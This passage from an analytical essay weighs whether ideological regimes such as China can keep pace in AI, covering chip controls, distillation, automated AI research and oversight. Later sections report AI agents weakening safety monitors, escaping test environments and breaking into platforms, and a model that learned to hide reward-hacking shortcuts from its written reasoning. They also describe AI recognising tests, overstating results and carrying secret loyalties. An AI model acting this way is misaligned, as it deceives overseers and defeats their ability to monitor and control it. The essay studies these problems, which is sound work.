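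The gap briefly seemed to close in July, when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best American models at designing web pages. It did much worse at hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network, and it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. ABC News reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one general index in July and ninth by September, after several American companies had released new models.

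Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. The Stanford index put it at 2.7%, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. The measured gap depends heavily on how difficult the tests are, as these results from CAISI illustrate.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (China) | GPT-5.5 (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition | 98.6% | 100% |
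| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 78.0% |
| Exploiting known flaws in browser software | 21.4% | 40.7% |

The gap can't be large on tests where both models score close to 100%, but on the two harder tests, GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as high. The gap may soon widen. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months.

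### Chips or ideology

A shortage of computing power seems a more likely explanation for the scores than doctrine, since communist ideology has no bearing on rewriting a program in another language. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans and had never been money.

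Chinese companies partly got round the bans by renting computers abroad, but an American rule has restricted this since 19 November 2026. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers.

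People in Chinese companies can blame Washington much more safely than they can blame the party, so their silence about ideology proves little. Europe is a better comparison, and it shows that freedom from doctrine is not enough to reach the frontier. European companies can buy the best chips and have no official doctrine to follow, yet the Stanford index counted only three notable new models from Europe in 2024, compared with 15 from China and 40 from the United States. The next edition counted 30 Chinese models and 50 American ones.

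Doctrine could still be slowing China by a month or two, and these figures are too rough to show so small a delay. It may also have contributed to the chip controls, since American officials justified them partly by China's human rights abuses. But the officials were at least as worried about China's armed forces, and a democratic China with the same military ambitions might have faced controls too.

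### Political demands in democracies

Democratic governments make political demands on AI as well. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it treats "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a destructive ideology. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images.

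A company that ignores the order can lose federal customers but is still allowed to sell its model to everyone else, while a Chinese company is not allowed to offer a noncompliant model to the public. The order could still have a wider effect if companies sell the same model to all their customers and change it to comply. A government that decides which views count as ideological can also use a demand for neutrality to promote its own views.

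Owners can impose their politics too. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI instructed its chatbot, Grok, not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and within days Grok was praising Hitler. After a public outcry the company apologised and changed the instructions. Grok's critics could speak freely, an advantage that defenders of open societies would expect. A Chinese company has no such critics to correct it when the official line is at fault.

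### Shortcuts for a country that is behind

The easiest shortcut to near-frontier AI is to download an open-weight model. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones. The strongest include Chinese models such as GLM-5.2, so China's lag may have been shorter than its seven-month average for part of the year.

The model is free to download, but running it requires chips. Z.ai's latest model has 750 billion parameters, which fill about 750 gigabytes if each takes one byte. A common AI chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a single copy needs at least ten chips. A ministry or a hacking unit could probably obtain that many despite sanctions, but a service for millions of people would need thousands.

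Another shortcut is distillation, in which a developer sends a better model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to answer in the same way. This saves much of the cost of discovering how to produce such answers. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation could undercut the chip controls. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that by July Anthropic was asking for tighter export controls. Anthropic competes with these companies and benefits from such controls, but Z.ai's delay suggests that distillation was helping.

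A company that distills a rival's models depends on that rival, much as Soviet computer makers depended on IBM when they copied its machines. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese AI capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and returning researchers. The larger the derived part, the more Chinese progress would slow along with America's.

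A thief who stole a model's weights would catch up with the victim at once, provided the thief had the chips to run the model. The weights would not supply the staff, equipment and methods needed to build the next model, so the thief would have to keep stealing. Stolen technical secrets could help the thief build that next model. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing information about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China.

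A doctrinaire government would have to retrain a copied or stolen model to make it politically acceptable. This probably wouldn't weaken the model much, since Perplexity retrained R1 to remove political censorship without any obvious loss of ability.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia, Iran and North Korea have not built a model near the frontier, and Althaus and Harris think it "next to impossible" for the most fanatical regimes to catch up. Russia is the best placed of the three. Its largest bank, Sberbank, trains its own models, though sanctions limit the supply of chips and many specialists have left. Another Russian bank, T-Bank, built its models on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. In Iran, researchers at the University of Tehran adapted Meta's Llama 2 to Persian. The American company Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used its model Claude to win and keep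 remote jobs at foreign technology companies under false identities.

Their distance from the frontier is weak evidence about the effects of doctrine. The private American investment reported in the Stanford index is more than nine times North Korea's annual output, so North Korea would be far behind regardless of what its government believed. All three can still use models that are only months old, as long as companies in China and elsewhere keep publishing them.

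## Whether automated AI research would remove the handicap

Ideological regimes have suffered most of their losses in science because they dismissed professors, engineers left, and officials were afraid to report failures. Automated AI research, in which AI systems design, run and interpret the experiments that improve AI, might let a regime manage without most of these people. The argument for this has four steps.

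1. AI systems become able to do all the work of AI research.
2. A regime that has such systems no longer needs scientists who think freely.
3. Unlike scientists, the systems cannot emigrate or refuse an order.
4. The regime's AI therefore improves as fast as that of an open society with as many chips.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes a broader version of the argument. Anyone who wants to seize power or keep it by force has so far needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and could be stopped if enough of them refused. A leader whose AI systems did their work would need far fewer of them. The report is mainly about coups, including coups in democracies, but the reasoning extends to scientists. Stalin's government fed its bomb designers well and tolerated their opinions because it could not replace them, and the physicists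 later used their standing to help the geneticists. A ruler with automated researchers would have little reason to give scientists such privileges.

### How much of the research AI does now

AI systems already do a large part of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise may not be due to better ability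 alone.

METR, a nonprofit in California that tests frontier models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on each task, fits a curve relating those times to the model's chance of success, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates this length at up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and finds that it doubles about every 3.6 months. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), finds that the doubling time hardly depends on the method, but that the lengths themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

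Real research is also messier than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% reliability, the tasks projected from METR's data are 33 times as long as those agents complete inside OpenAI.

The agents nevertheless seem to be speeding up progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and it guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

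AI systems do much worse when nobody has specified the task well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent, with six days, $3,000 of AI use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering unaided and proposed sensible directions, but they soon dropped their most ambitious ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They also presented weak negative results as real findings and left more than half of their budget unspent. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

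Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. But Epoch AI found a similar weakness in October 2026, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models, which had already been exposed to the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

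### Why checkable work comes first

Developers train models for this kind of work largely by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that scored well. This requires scoring that is quick, cheap and hard to fool. A computer can run code or check a sum in moments, so it can score millions of attempts. But nobody can score the choice of a research direction until someone has pursued it, perhaps for months, and even then experts may disagree. Consistent with this, Epoch AI finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics.

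People are left with the decisions that are slow to prove right or wrong, such as which question to study, whether the evidence is good enough, and when to give up. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction.

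The part of a project that isn't automated limits how much automation can speed up the whole, which engineers call Amdahl's law. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, use it to argue that even a hundredfold speed-up of the checkable work might do little for overall progress. In a hypothetical project, checkable work takes 80% of the time and judgement takes 20%. If AI does the checkable work 100 times faster, the project takes 0.8/100 + 0.2, or about 21% of the original time. That is almost five times faster, but judgement now takes up 96% of the new total.

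Partial automation can make a dogmatic regime's handicap worse. Suppose that fear and doctrine double the time that judgement takes, because scientists wait for permission or dare not abandon a leader's favourite idea, but do not affect the checkable work. Before automation, the regime's project takes 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 times as long as its rival's. When both sides automate the checkable work, the regime's time falls to 0.408 and its rival's to 0.208, so the regime takes almost twice as long. Partial automation helps the regime catch up only if its main problem was a shortage of engineers for the checkable work, as it may be in Iran.

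But the remaining human share may shrink quickly. METR finds that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. But according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google reports that its model Gemini 4 Argon has not reached the company's warning thresholds for automated AI research. If AI systems learned to choose questions and judge evidence as well as the best scientists, a regime that let them use that judgement could lose almost all of its handicap in research.

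### Researchers that cannot leave

A trained model is easier to keep than a scientist. Göttingen needed decades to recover from the loss of its mathematicians, whereas the owner of a model can start another copy in minutes if chips are available. A model will not emigrate, but a thief can copy it. Such a theft does less harm than a physicist's emigration because the owner still has the original, though the rival gains a researcher's full abilities in either case.

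OpenAI's November survey gives a rough idea of how many people agents can already replace. The median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep them. If output is proportional to headcount, 60 people with agents do at least as much as 100 without. Germany dismissed a much smaller share of its scientists after 1933, so in numbers such a tool could have more than made up for the loss. It would not have replaced the few outstanding scientists Germany lost, whose judgement is the hardest part to automate. Germany's rivals would also have had the tool, and if agents multiply everyone's output by the same factor, a country with 20% fewer scientists still produces 20% less.

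Whether a model can refuse depends on who controls it. An American company can train its model to reject some requests and close a foreign government's account. A regime that has the model's parameters can train most refusals away, much as Perplexity trained the censorship out of DeepSeek's R1. A model that never refuses may still fail to do what its owner wants. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

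The people who train the AI could also become a new threat to the ruler. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that developers could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a dictator fears that a competent adviser might join a plot. If he replaced all his advisers with AI, he would have to trust whoever trained it. A mediocre engineer chosen for loyalty to him would be less able than a better one to find a secret loyalty that someone else had planted.

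### Chips, a model and a listener

Automated researchers need chips to run on as well as chips for their experiments. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. At the median rate, a staff of 1,000 working 250 days a year would use $600 million of AI annually, about as much as North Korea's estimated spending on nuclear weapons. A regime that ran its own copy of a model would avoid the list price but have to obtain the hardware.

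Access to chips could matter even more once AI research depends less on people. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, observes that research at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed without running short of computing power, which is evidence against the strongest claims that faster research must run short of it. But he thinks a shortage could still slow progress later, partly because some improvements may appear only when developers train at a larger scale. In that case, export controls on chips would hold a regime back more than dismissing professors would.

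The regime also needs a capable model to start from, which it could download or steal. If the four-month lag of the best open-weight models also applies to METR's measure of task length, which doubles every 3.6 months, those models can manage tasks a little less than half as long as the best closed models can (2^(4/3.6) is about 2.2). Companies keep stronger models for their own use, so someone who starts from a public model is further behind than that. As with Soviet computers, the same delay leaves the regime further behind when progress speeds up.

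Money and hardware cannot make a leader accept an unwelcome result. In Epoch AI's experiment, the models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved, even though nobody had threatened them. Kirgis and colleagues had their agents send drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that human experts made later. The agents added caveats but continued in the same direction. A regime could therefore get candid criticism from AI without tolerating dissidents, but someone with authority would still have to act on it. In 1959 Mao had some true reports about the famine but preferred the false ones. A leader who disliked an AI adviser's reports could also have it retrained until it agreed with him.

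### A penalty on written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, developers can read it to see what the model is doing. In October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google described a training run that made this reasoning less reliable. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally also applied to the written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A supervisor who counted only the open admissions would have thought that the problem was disappearing. Google gave the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

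Suppose, for example, that honest work earns a model 60 points on average and a shortcut that fools the scoring program earns 90. With no penalty, the model gains nothing by concealing the shortcut. If the developer then deducts 50 points whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, an open shortcut earns 40, but an unmentioned one still earns 90, so training favours concealment over both openness and honest work. The penalty would work as intended only if the scoring program could detect the shortcut even when the reasoning doesn't mention it.

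Frightened subordinates face similar incentives. If a county chief loses his post for reporting a poor harvest, his successor will report a good one even though there is no more grain. The developer and the government both punished the report because they could not observe what it described.

The comparison fails in several ways, some of which favour the regime. A county chief knows he is lying and fears what will happen if he stops. A model can mislead without fear, and perhaps without any intention to deceive, because training strengthens whatever scored well. A developer can also examine a model far more thoroughly than Beijing could examine its officials, whose harvest reports it had few ways to check. The developer can give the model thousands of problems with known answers, repeat the test on a copy from before the penalty, and compare the results. Google, for example, could measure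 the unmentioned shortcuts.

Other differences make models harder to check. Chinese provinces exaggerated their harvests by different amounts, and a suspicious leader could send an inspector who had nothing to do with the harvest. Copies of one model share the same faults, including any caused by a mistake in training, so a second copy is a poor check on the first. A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it than at other times.

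### Whether a fearful regime would notice

The Soviet bomb project kept its reports fairly honest because everyone knew it would end in a test that no one could fake. An AI system's abilities can be tested in a similar way. A minister can check whether it breaks into a network or whether its code runs. No such test exists for honesty, because a system that deceives its owners well may give the same answers as an honest one. A regime that copied Beria's methods could therefore succeed in making its AI more powerful but do badly at finding out whether the AI was under control. Open societies have the same difficulty, but they rely less on frightened people to report what they find.

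Engineers at any laboratory might discover that a model's outputs were deceptive. In a dogmatic state, they would have to tell a superior that the leader's favourite project was unreliable, perhaps after he had announced its success. Good tests would not help if the engineers kept quiet about the results. The designers of the Chernobyl reactor left a known fault uncorrected, even though the Soviet system was by then far less brutal than it had been under Stalin.

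Unlike ordinary secrecy, doctrine gives a regime a reason to penalise forbidden ideas in a model's written reasoning as well as in its answers, particularly if users can read the reasoning. The regime would then be doing deliberately what Google did by accident. This is dangerous because the model could learn to leave the forbidden considerations out of its reasoning while still acting on them, and its supervisors would lose their best way of seeing how it reached its conclusions. A regime could avoid this by exempting its research models from doctrine, as China's rules on public services already allow. But it would need to know that the exemption mattered, and the people who could explain why would have to ask permission for a model to consider heretical ideas.

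### Stopping and disclosing

Central control has an advantage in a crisis. A ruler with authority over every laboratory in the country could stop them all on the same day, while an American company that pauses may lose ground to competitors that do not. Even within OpenAI, restricting one model mostly shifted computing to others. In August 2026 the company limited where researchers could use its new model, Astra, because of early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers used more for other models, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

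A ruler who can stop a project, however, will do so only if he hears about the danger and cares more about it than about the delay. Marshal Nedelin, for example, knew that his missile was leaking and sat down beside it anyway. A dictator would have one strong motive for caution, because an AI he could not control would threaten his rule. But he would probably look first for signs of disloyalty, and a model that had learned to hide its shortcuts might show none.

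Companies in open societies have not kept their systems under reliable control either. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That month, agents also compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. METR independently investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that about 700 agents had taken part. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that agents had escaped from testing environments at least 80 times.

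OpenAI's staff could speak publicly about the dangers. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Pyotr Kapitza made a much narrower complaint about the Soviet bomb project in a private letter to Stalin, and was removed as director of his institute.

The disclosure was incomplete, however. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company was less sure and called a higher figure plausible. Readers learned of the difference because METR had seen both versions and was free to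 describe it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic chose to give METR this access, and a company with more to hide might refuse.

These incidents help show how openness affects what happens after a failure. Google published its training mistake, so engineers at other laboratories could check whether they had made it too. Soviet operators of similar reactors got no such warning after the accident near Leningrad in 1975. The incidents can't show whether open societies control AI better than dictatorships do, because a government that hides its failures will always have fewer on record.
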